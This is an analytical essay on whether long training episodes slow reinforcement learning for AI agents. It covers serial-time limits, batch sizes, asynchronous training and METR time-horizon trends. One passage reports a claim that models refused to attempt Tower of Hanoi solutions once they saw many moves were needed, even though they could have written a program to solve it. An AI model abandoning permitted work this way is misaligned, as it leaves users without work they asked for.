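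A language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning isn't parallel in this sense, because each token depends on the ones before it. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect that some hard tasks need long episodes rather than many short attempts. It doesn't set a minimum number of policy updates, since the agent could do all the serial work within one episode. A slow learning process may also find a policy that runs quickly.

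Liu and colleagues argue, less formally, that learning also has a serial part. To get an unbiased measurement of a policy's reward, the learner generally has to play an episode through step by step. Running episodes in parallel doesn't shorten this, though a learner can stop early and use a critic's less reliable prediction of the remaining reward.

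## When time rather than compute limits a run

Adding chips shortens a run only while larger batches reduce the number of updates it needs. McCandlish and colleagues warned in 2018 that if developers can't divide a run among enough chips, it "may take too much serial time" to be practical, however much compute they have. We can combine their critical batch formula with the length of an episode to find when this happens. The resulting condition is derived from the parts explained so far and is not a published result.

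### The condition

Suppose a cluster can run C episodes at once, every episode takes time T, and training is synchronous. The best batch size is then C. A smaller batch leaves machines idle, and a larger one needs a second wave of episodes, which would do more good as a separate update. The critical batch formula gives the number of updates, and each update takes about T, so

run time = T × minimum updates × (1 + critical batch / C)

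This is the sum of two parts:

serial part = T × minimum updates

compute part = T × minimum episodes / C

If C is far below the critical batch, the compute part dominates, and doubling the chips nearly halves the run. Li and colleagues at Tencent cite a classic case from image recognition, where 32 times as many GPUs and a batch 32 times as large cut training from 29 hours to 1. If C is far above the critical batch, the run takes little longer than the serial part, and more chips do almost nothing. The two parts are equal when C equals the critical batch. At that point, doubling the chips saves a quarter of the time, and no number of chips can save more than half. Serial time is therefore the main limit when

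C > critical batch

The episode time T multiplies both parts, so shortening episodes by 10% shortens the run by 10% in either case, provided the cluster can still run C of them at once. In practice, T is the length of a whole round, including stragglers and the update.

The condition also helps a developer decide how many episodes to run at once on each chip. In the earlier memory-bandwidth example, a group of chips took 2.5 times as long to finish each episode when it ran 200 at once instead of 50. With a critical batch of 32,768 and 40 such groups, the run would finish 27% sooner with 200 episodes per group than with 50. With 400 groups, it would finish 25% sooner with 50 per group than with 200. A developer close to the serial limit is therefore better off using extra chips to make each episode faster.

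### From updates to days

In the Tencent runs, the model reached the same mathematics score after 120 updates of 1,024 episodes each, 15 updates of 8,192, or 6 updates of 32,768. If each episode took eight hours and the cluster could run a whole batch at once, these runs would take 40, 5 and 2 days respectively. The last row of the table is for a run with several thousand updates, as in the longest published runs on short problems.

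| Updates | 1-hour episodes | 8-hour episodes | Week-long episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 hours | 2 days | 6 weeks |
| 15 | 15 hours | 5 days | 15 weeks |
| 120 | 5 days | 40 days | 2.3 years |
| 3,000 | 125 days | 2.7 years | 57 years |

With Tencent's counts, eight-hour episodes are no obstacle. A developer could choose the 40-day run to use fewer machines. Going from 15 updates to 6 saves three days but takes about 74,000 more episodes, or 590,000 hours of agent time. The actual totals would be higher, because these counts exclude episodes the system filtered out.

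A synchronous run with eight-hour episodes becomes impractical at 3,000 updates. With week-long episodes, even 15 updates take more than three months, and the developer needs 8,192 agents working in parallel throughout.

### The most important unknown

Rearranging the formula gives the number of machines needed to meet a deadline. If R is the number of episode lengths that fit into the run,

episodes at once = critical batch × minimum updates / (R − minimum updates)

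A 90-day run can fit 270 eight-hour episodes in a row. The fit to the Tencent runs gave a minimum of 3 updates and a critical batch of 32,768, so running about 370 episodes at once would be enough to finish in that time. The table shows what happens if the minimum is higher.

| Minimum updates | Episodes at once, critical batch 1,024 | Episodes at once, critical batch 32,768 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 128 | 4,096 |
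| 100 | 602 | 19,275 |
| 200 | 2,926 | 93,623 |
| 260 | 26,624 | 851,968 |
| 270 or more | impossible | impossible |

The minimum number of updates matters more than any other unknown here, because an error in it can make the run impossible. Its plausible range is also very wide, from 3 for the Tencent target to perhaps thousands for a task with many skills that build on one another. An error in the critical batch changes the size of the cluster in the same proportion, and a rich developer may be able to afford a larger cluster.

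The critical batch size is uncertain too. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, making eight updates from each round of answers. As they raised the learning rate tenfold, the critical size of a round fell from about 9,000 answers to about 2,000. They scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so larger rounds meant fewer but longer steps. Longer steps lose more progress to overshooting, especially at a high learning rate.

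They also found that large rounds make training collapse sooner as well as progress faster. Without clipping, training collapsed after 30,000 to 50,000 answers, whether a round contained 512 or 4,096. If those answers had been eight-hour episodes, the run with small rounds would have collapsed after 27 days and the run with large rounds after two or three. With clipping, training lasted about twice as long before collapsing with small rounds and about four times as long with large ones.

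These counts may not carry over from short mathematics problems to long agent tasks. Li and colleagues at Tencent stress that changing the model, data, reward or training stage creates a new learning problem, so a developer has to measure the effect of batch size again.

Wei and colleagues found more gradient noise in longer episodes, and noise raises the critical batch but not the minimum number of updates. On that evidence alone, longer tasks would make compute, rather than time, the main limit more often. But the number of updates an agent needs to reach a given score matters most, and it has the least evidence for long tasks. Wei and colleagues stopped all their language-model runs after a fixed number of updates, 800 for mathematics and 200 for terminal agents, so their runs can't establish how many an agent needs.

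### What asynchronous training changes

For asynchronous training, let k be the number of full-strength updates that a developer can make during one episode without harming the training. Each batch then contains C/k episodes, and

run time = T × minimum updates × (1/k + critical batch / C)

The serial part shrinks by a factor of k and the compute part stays the same, so the boundary moves from C = critical batch to C = k × critical batch. Asynchronous training therefore relaxes the serial limit, but the developer needs k times as many machines to get most of the benefit.

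The answer depends on k, and estimates of k from the evidence on stale data vary widely. The table again assumes eight-hour episodes, a minimum of 3,000 updates and a critical batch size of 32,768.

| Tolerance for stale data | k | Serial part | Episodes at once where the two parts are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (synchronous) | 1 | 1,000 days | 33,000 |
| Ceiling on lag × learning rate | 1.24 | 806 days | 41,000 |
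| Lag of 8 at full learning rate | 8 | 125 days | 262,000 |
| Lag of 1,024 at full learning rate | 1,024 | 1 day | 34 million |

The second row uses a normal learning rate of one millionth and the largest product of lag and learning rate that Song and colleagues found to be stable. Training was stable in other experiments at much larger products, so this row is probably too pessimistic.

A lag of 8 is closer to what developers report. In the talk *Scaling to Long Horizons*, Taylor and Taylor (2026), two founders of General Reasoning, say that up to eight updates of lag is normally fine in their experience. They warn that episodes lasting weeks would exceed this limit and leave GPUs idle. With week-long episodes, a limit of 8 allows one update every 21 hours, or about 100 in 90 days. The developer could keep the GPUs busy with larger batches, but beyond the critical batch size the extra work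 would achieve little.

Any fixed tolerance gives only a one-time gain. A tolerance of 8 makes eight-hour episodes as manageable as one-hour episodes are in a synchronous run, but if episodes then double in length, the serial part doubles too.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* describes a method that tolerates much staler answers. Training has four stages, each of which generates a large stock of answers and then makes 1,024 updates from it. The whole run makes 4,096 updates from four rounds of generation, whereas standard GRPO needed 1,024 rounds. The method widens the clipping range and discards any below-average answer containing a token that the current model would almost never write. On mathematics, it matched or beat standard GRPO for four of five models, and training was 1.53 times as fast on average.

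Four rounds of eight-hour episodes would take 32 hours if the cluster could run all of a stage's episodes at once. With 1,024 episodes per update, each stage has about a million episodes. The earlier cluster, with 49,152 episodes in progress, would need about four weeks for all four stages, so the limit would be compute rather than serial time.

Four rounds also may not be enough for a hard agent task. Skills that build on one another need fresh episodes at each stage, so the serial part can't fall below T times the number of fresh rounds the task requires, however large k is.

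Taylor and Taylor suggest updating the model before an episode ends, using a critic's estimate in place of the final reward. If the critic gave a usable estimate every four hours during a week-long episode, the model could be updated 42 times before the final reward arrived. This would shorten T itself, but the estimates may be biased. The critic also has to learn from finished episodes which early decisions lead to success, so on a new kind of task, the first episodes it learns from would still take a week.

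### Why a run cannot simply last longer

A developer who needs more updates could extend the run by another year. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, presents the usual argument against this. Suppose a developer wants as much training compute as possible by a fixed deadline. Starting earlier leaves more time to train, but starting later lets the developer buy better chips.

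If the compute that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year, a run of length L that ends at the deadline gets compute proportional to

e^(−gL) × L

Shortening the run by a small amount d improves the hardware by a fraction g × d and loses a fraction d/L of the training time. The two effects balance when

L = 1/g

A longer run would do worse than one that started later on better chips. The same reasoning applies to anything else that improves while the developer waits, so its growth rate adds to g.

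| What improves while the developer waits | Growth rate per year | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and algorithms, updated estimate | 1.40 | 8.6 months |

Epoch AI's updated estimate assumes that the compute algorithms need falls to a third of its previous level each year, and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much compute per dollar each year. The uncertainty range is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The estimate leaves out growing budgets because developers can add new chips during a run. If they couldn't, hardware growth would matter more. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A developer whose hardware grew at that pace, but who had to fix its cluster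 at the start, would do best with a run of about six months.

The model has to change for runs limited by serial time, because better chips can't make up for a late start when the run needs more rounds. If only algorithmic progress counts, at a factor of three a year, the longest worthwhile run is 1/ln 3 years, or about 11 months. That is enough time for about 1,000 synchronous rounds of eight-hour episodes or 47 rounds of week-long ones. This estimate assumes that better algorithms reduce the number of updates as fast as they reduce compute, which nobody seems to have measured. Going from 90 days to 11 months gives less than four times as many rounds, which is small compared with the uncertainty in how many rounds a task needs.

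Developers don't seem to choose run lengths the way the model describes. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, which came out of a 2023 mentorship program at Epoch, examined 95 training runs. The average run used a GPU model that was 2.54 years old and cost roughly twice as much per FLOP as the best available. Longer runs didn't use worse hardware, though they would have if developers were trading hardware quality against run length. New chips appear only every year or two, so delaying a typical run by a few weeks gains nothing, and the developer keeps its chips after the run.

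The objection weakens the explanation for the limit more than the limit itself. The longest run in the data took six months, which exceeded only the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months at the time. In a reply published with *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a member of Epoch agrees that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expects a limit of about a year to hold while progress stays fast. Recent large runs often took up to 90 days, according to the reply.

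Long runs also slow down the research that leads up to them. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that developers spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, such as experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Experiments on eight-hour tasks have the same serial limit as the final run. A developer can test ten learning rates side by side, but an experiment that depends on an earlier result has to wait for it. Song and colleagues advise checking a chosen setting over the full intended length of a run because a collapse may come late, so the check for a three-month run also takes three months.

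### Successive runs from one model

A developer can avoid some of the cost of delay by releasing a model, training it further, and releasing the improved version a few months later. The updates add up across releases, and the developer can earn money before the whole sequence is finished. It can also change its training method between runs, while Epoch's model doesn't allow for changes during a run.

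SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series by further training GPT-4o, and that its gains over 18 months came from this training. About 1,600 rounds of eight-hour episodes, run back to back, fit in 18 months. However, the updates would not accumulate in the weights across releases if each run started again from GPT-4o instead of continuing from the last release.

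The escape is partial because it doesn't produce more rounds per month. It also ends when the developer moves to a new pre-trained model, whose weights contain none of the earlier updates. The new model can learn by imitating stored episodes from the old one, which may restore the old skills quickly because those episodes already exist. It has to run new episodes to learn skills beyond those.

### Longer episodes also need more compute

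So far the size of the cluster has been independent of episode length, but longer episodes usually take more compute as well. Generating an episode of n tokens takes about

2 × N × n + a × n²

FLOP, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token. The second term is the compute used to compare each token with all earlier ones, and a depends on the model's design. Doubling the number of tokens therefore at least doubles the FLOP, and can nearly quadruple it if the context is very long.

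Computing the update takes about 6 × N × n more operations, so generation accounts for only about a quarter of the operations on shorter episodes. Generation can still take most of the chips' time, because chips spend so long reading memory when they generate text. In the terminal-agent runs by Wei and colleagues, generation took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU-hours.

Longer episodes also need larger caches, so fewer of them fit on the same chips. Li and colleagues at Tencent give a formula for the number, which is roughly

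episodes that fit = (usable memory − weights) / cache per episode

If episodes take twice as long and write twice as many tokens, the same chips can hold only about half as many episodes at once. T doubles and C halves, so the compute part of the run quadruples while the serial part doubles. If the agent spends the extra time waiting for a test suite, it adds less to its cache, so the compute part grows more slowly.

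The example run needs at least 100 updates, has a critical batch of 32,768 and uses a cluster that can hold 32,768 eight-hour episodes. The third row assumes that the true gradient stays the same size and that noise grows as fast as the bound from Wei and colleagues then allows.

| Run | Serial part | Compute part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-hour episodes | 33 days | 33 days | 67 days |
| 16-hour episodes, same chips | 67 days | 133 days | 200 days |
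| 16-hour episodes, critical batch also doubles | 67 days | 267 days | 333 days |
| The same with eight times the chips | 67 days | 33 days | 100 days |

Both limits affect the length of the run in every row. Doubling the episode length extends a two-month run to more than six months, mostly because there are too few chips. Buying more chips shortens it to about three months, but no number of chips can bring it below 67 days.

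Which part grows faster depends on how quickly the developer adds hardware. The ratio between them is the critical batch divided by C. If each doubling of episode length halves the number of episodes that fit, the developer needs twice as many chips to keep the ratio constant, or four times as many if the critical batch doubles too. The total computing power of chips sold worldwide doubles every nine months, and a developer adding hardware at that pace would need nine to 18 months. If episode length doubles more slowly than that, serial time becomes the larger part of the run.

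## The predicted slowdown and the record since 2025

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that long episodes would hold AI agents back. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him that reliable computer-use agents would exist by the end of 2026. Asked to do a user's taxes, such an agent would search emails and orders for receipts, chase missing invoices and file the form. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) bet against them. His first reason was the two-hour wait before anyone can grade the agent's work. "This seems like this should slow down progress," he wrote, after pointing out that he isn't an AI researcher.

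Patel also expected a slowdown because developers had no large collection of computer-use recordings for pre-training, and because even simple ideas take years to get working. Neither reason depends on episode length. He didn't say how large the slowdown would be. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would handle a small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, and that forecast is still unresolved.

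When Patel announced his essay prize in April 2026, he thought progress had been fast and might be speeding up. *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* asks what the earlier intuition had missed. It mentions two expected limits. Long tasks yield less reward per FLOP, and developers had already multiplied their reinforcement learning compute many times over between GPT-4 and o3 and couldn't soon do so again. Both limits concern compute, so an entrant could answer the question without discussing elapsed time. More than 600 people entered, but all three prizes went to essays on other questions.

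### Information per FLOP

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worked out the compute argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He counts the bits of information that a model can learn from. In pre-training, the model predicts each token and then sees the correct one, which gives it at most 16 bits early on and about 3 bits later. An agent with a pass-or-fail grade gets far less. By the standard formula, the most it can learn from one episode's grade is

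−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits, where p is its success rate. That is 1 bit at a success rate of 50% and 0.08 bits at 1%.

Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Training on such tasks would therefore yield less than one bit of information per million tokens, or roughly a millionth as much per FLOP as pre-training. He adds that these figures are only upper limits. A grader that gives partial credit can provide more than one bit, and knowing whether a task succeeded is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a comment on a web page.

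More chips can make up for this inefficiency. At 67 tokens a second, an episode of a million tokens takes about four hours. If a developer runs 10,000 such episodes at once, the model can get up to 10,000 bits in those four hours, but still in only one round. The table shows how some common changes affect the two problems.

| Change | Information per FLOP | Time until the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Run ten times as many episodes in parallel | same | same |
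| Generate tokens twice as fast | same | up to half |
| Give partial credit at the end | higher | same |
| Add an hour-long test before grading | almost the same | an hour longer |

Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who objects that a model trained on month-long projects would learn only one bit from each month of work. This is true of a single agent, but 10,000 agents would return up to 10,000 bits a month. A synchronous run would still complete only twelve rounds a year.

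Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning will keep producing deep skill in the areas developers train on, but fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with larger pre-trained models. He doesn't conclude that progress must slow down. Patel's argument about delay, by contrast, implies slower progress on long tasks even where developers are trying hardest.

### How the time horizon works

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of progress on long tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly the form

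probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. If b is 1, an agent with a horizon of eight hours succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks and a third of 16-hour tasks.

The human completion times are uncertain, especially for long tasks, where METR sometimes has to rely on estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The true doubling time might still be different if METR gave its harder tasks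 to stronger people, a bias that the public data can't reveal.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans also doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes a slowdown since early 2025 less likely, because the best models had already passed the easier range by then.

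### Faster than the old trend

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, though METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible acceleration to every four months in 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The last column of the table shows what horizons would have been at the old seven-month rate.

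| Date | Longest horizon, about | At the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1 h | 1 h |
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h | 2.2 h |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 3 h |
| November 2026 | 27 h | 7.2 h |

The final figure isn't strictly comparable with the others because it comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed them because its older tasks had become too easy. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, even if the November figure were too high by a factor of 2.3, the horizon would be nearly 12 hours, well above the old trend.

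Progress in 2026 also kept up with a forecast by Cotra, who follows these measurements closely. In January, she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought that was much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November figure is close to her January forecast, though it was measured on different tasks.

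These are mostly software tasks, and Patel was writing about computer use. METR also looked at other kinds of work, including computer use, and reports similar exponential growth from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. In OpenAI's tests of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than its predecessor and finished in about half the time, the opposite of what we would expect if episode length were limiting progress on this skill. But those tasks took the agent about 40 minutes, much less than a week of chasing invoices.

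### Where progress looks slower

METR's new tests include work that requires judgment, and agents did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on hard-to-score tasks.

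Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures of AI capability and found a similar pattern. The three measures that had accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. That fits Ord's guess that progress would be narrower, but developers also chose to work on these subjects, which would produce the same pattern.

The weakness in judgment is probably not the predicted slowdown, because episode length is unlikely to be its cause. A model can write an evaluation or score an argument fairly quickly, but no automatic grader can reliably tell a good one from a bad one. Weakness in choosing a research direction is a better candidate, because success there is slow to confirm. It is also hard to define, however, and it is difficult to determine which of the two problems is responsible.

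Naam (2026) raises a stronger objection to the record in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared METR-style projections, which convert a model's score on an index of many benchmarks into a time horizon, with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026.

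If Naam is right, progress on messy real work is slower than METR's main figure suggests. METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that agents do worse on messy tasks. But this wouldn't show that progress has slowed down. Showing that would require internal figures from before the tasks became long, and four months is a short period.

### Faster agents and faster chips

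The simplest explanation for the continued progress is that agents need much less time than people for the same task. If an agent works four times as fast as a person, a 27-hour task takes it less than seven hours. The table assumes that developers train on tasks at the model's horizon, that this speed ratio stays the same and that training is synchronous. The last row extends the current trend by three doublings.

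| Date | Human time | Episode time | Most rounds in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1 h | 15 min | 8,640 |
| November 2026 | 27 h | 6.75 h | 320 |
| October 2027, if the trend holds | 216 h | 54 h | 40 |

Several hundred rounds are enough for agent runs like the published ones, most of which had 200 updates or fewer. So someone who accepts the condition for a time-limited run had reason to expect a slowdown by now only if they thought agents needed thousands of updates. The limit is more likely to matter in the last row, where 40 rounds would be fewer than the 48 updates in the Alibaba run, though asynchronous training could allow several times as many updates as rounds.

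A fourfold speed advantage only delays the problem, because it offsets two doublings of the horizon, or about seven months of growth at the current rate. The advantage would have to keep growing to cancel out the trend, and it may shrink on tasks that consist largely of waiting for experiments.

Faster inference has the same limitation. Speculative decoding roughly doubles generation speed in training at best, and newer hardware has probably helped the largest models more, as Nesov's argument about memory implies. But the horizon has grown about 27-fold since March 2025, or nearly five doublings. Doubling generation speed offsets at most one of those, and less if the agent spends half its time on tools.

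### Learning long tasks from shorter ones

A developer may not have to train on tasks as long as the ones the model can do. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability q, and a single mistake ruins the result. It then succeeds half the time when

n = ln 2 ÷ −ln q

An agent that is 99% reliable per step can complete a 69-step task about half the time. At 99.5%, it can complete a 138-step task equally often, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can handle. Because the agent can practise individual steps in short episodes, on this account horizons could grow quickly without any hours-long training episodes.

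METR's data suggest that this is only a partial explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded about half the time overall. It succeeded on all six attempts at about a third of the tasks and failed all six at another third. If its failures were random slips, only about 3% of the tasks would have had such uniform results. Some of that split comes from differences in length and difficulty within the range. But the agent also seems to have lacked skills that some tasks required, and more practice at steps it already knew wouldn't supply them.

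Goedecke suggests that one of the missing traits was persistence. He cites an Apple paper that tested models' reasoning on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. According to Goedecke, the models failed because they refused to try once they recognized that a solution needed hundreds of moves, even though they could easily have written a program to solve it. A model that learns not to give up could improve on many long tasks at once, and persistence might not take many updates to teach.

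However, he thinks models learned this persistence through training on longer and longer episodes. If so, long episodes helped cause the sudden improvement in agents in late 2025. *KLong*'s results fit either view, because its agent first learned under short time limits and then improved further as those limits grew. No leading developer has published a clean test, which would train two copies of a model for the same number of updates, one on short tasks and one on long ones, and compare them on long tasks.

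### Better starting models and larger batches

Another entry for Patel's prize, *Why is AI still scaling?*, argues that he focused on the wrong part of training. It attributes most of the progress to pre-training, along with better data and better products such as coding tools. In this view, reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that the pre-trained model already has. The essay points out that the jumps to Claude 3.7, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.2 all came with new pre-trained models.

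This would reduce the number of updates as well as the compute, because a more capable agent produces useful episodes from the first round. The gains from reinforcement learning also follow an S-shaped curve, so a developer who moves to a new pre-trained model every year or so can get the quick early gains each time and skip the slow later ones.

Better pre-training can explain some of the jumps in horizons, but probably not the whole trend. By the essay's own account, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 did not come from a new pre-trained model, and SemiAnalysis attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to further training of GPT-4o. Horizons also rose quickly during that period.

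Larger batches could also have compensated for longer episodes. In Tencent's experiments on mathematics problems, a batch eight times as large needed an eighth as many updates, with no increase in the total number of episodes. Ord's calculation that each episode carries very little information gives developers another reason to run many at once. But nobody has published the batch sizes behind successive leading models, so there is no way to check whether they grew as tasks got longer, or whether that growth accounts for the record.

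Goedecke mainly answers that developers may use their chips far better than before. He thinks obvious mistakes matter more than clever ideas in software this complex, and mentions a story that OpenAI's first GPT-4 run added up many small numbers in a format too imprecise for the total. Fixing a mistake like that could reduce serial time if it made each update more effective. A fix that only put idle chips to use would lower the cost of a run without shortening long episodes.

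He also doubts that people can tell how fast AI is improving once it is about as capable as they are. That is a fair criticism of impressions, but METR compares agents with measured human completion times, and its trend has continued well past the point where most people could judge the agents' work just by looking at it.

### Costs that a fast trend can hide

A fast trend rules out only a slowdown large enough to outweigh all the other improvements, so a smaller one may still have occurred. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, makes the general point that steady AI progress is the sum of many hard-won advances and would have slowed without them. Asynchronous training, corrections for stale data and faster environments may be among those advances. Developers would have little reason to put so much work into them if waiting for episodes did no harm, though the expense of idle chips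 alone would justify much of that work.

AI's help with research could also hide a slowdown from long episodes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI helps with the research. If this help had multiplied the pace by 2.9 and long episodes had cut it by 30%, the models would still be improving at about twice the earlier pace, and an outsider would see only the acceleration. METR's uncertainty range, 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, is easily wide enough to allow for a loss of that size.

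The assessment contains some evidence against a serious bottleneck. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. METR had access to internal information, so its view counts for more than an outsider's impression. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

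Measuring the effect of serial time would require the average episode length, the update interval and the number of updates for several generations of a leading model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish these figures. The Alibaba run, with its 1.93-hour episodes and 48 updates, is one of the few large agent runs whose serial time outsiders can calculate.
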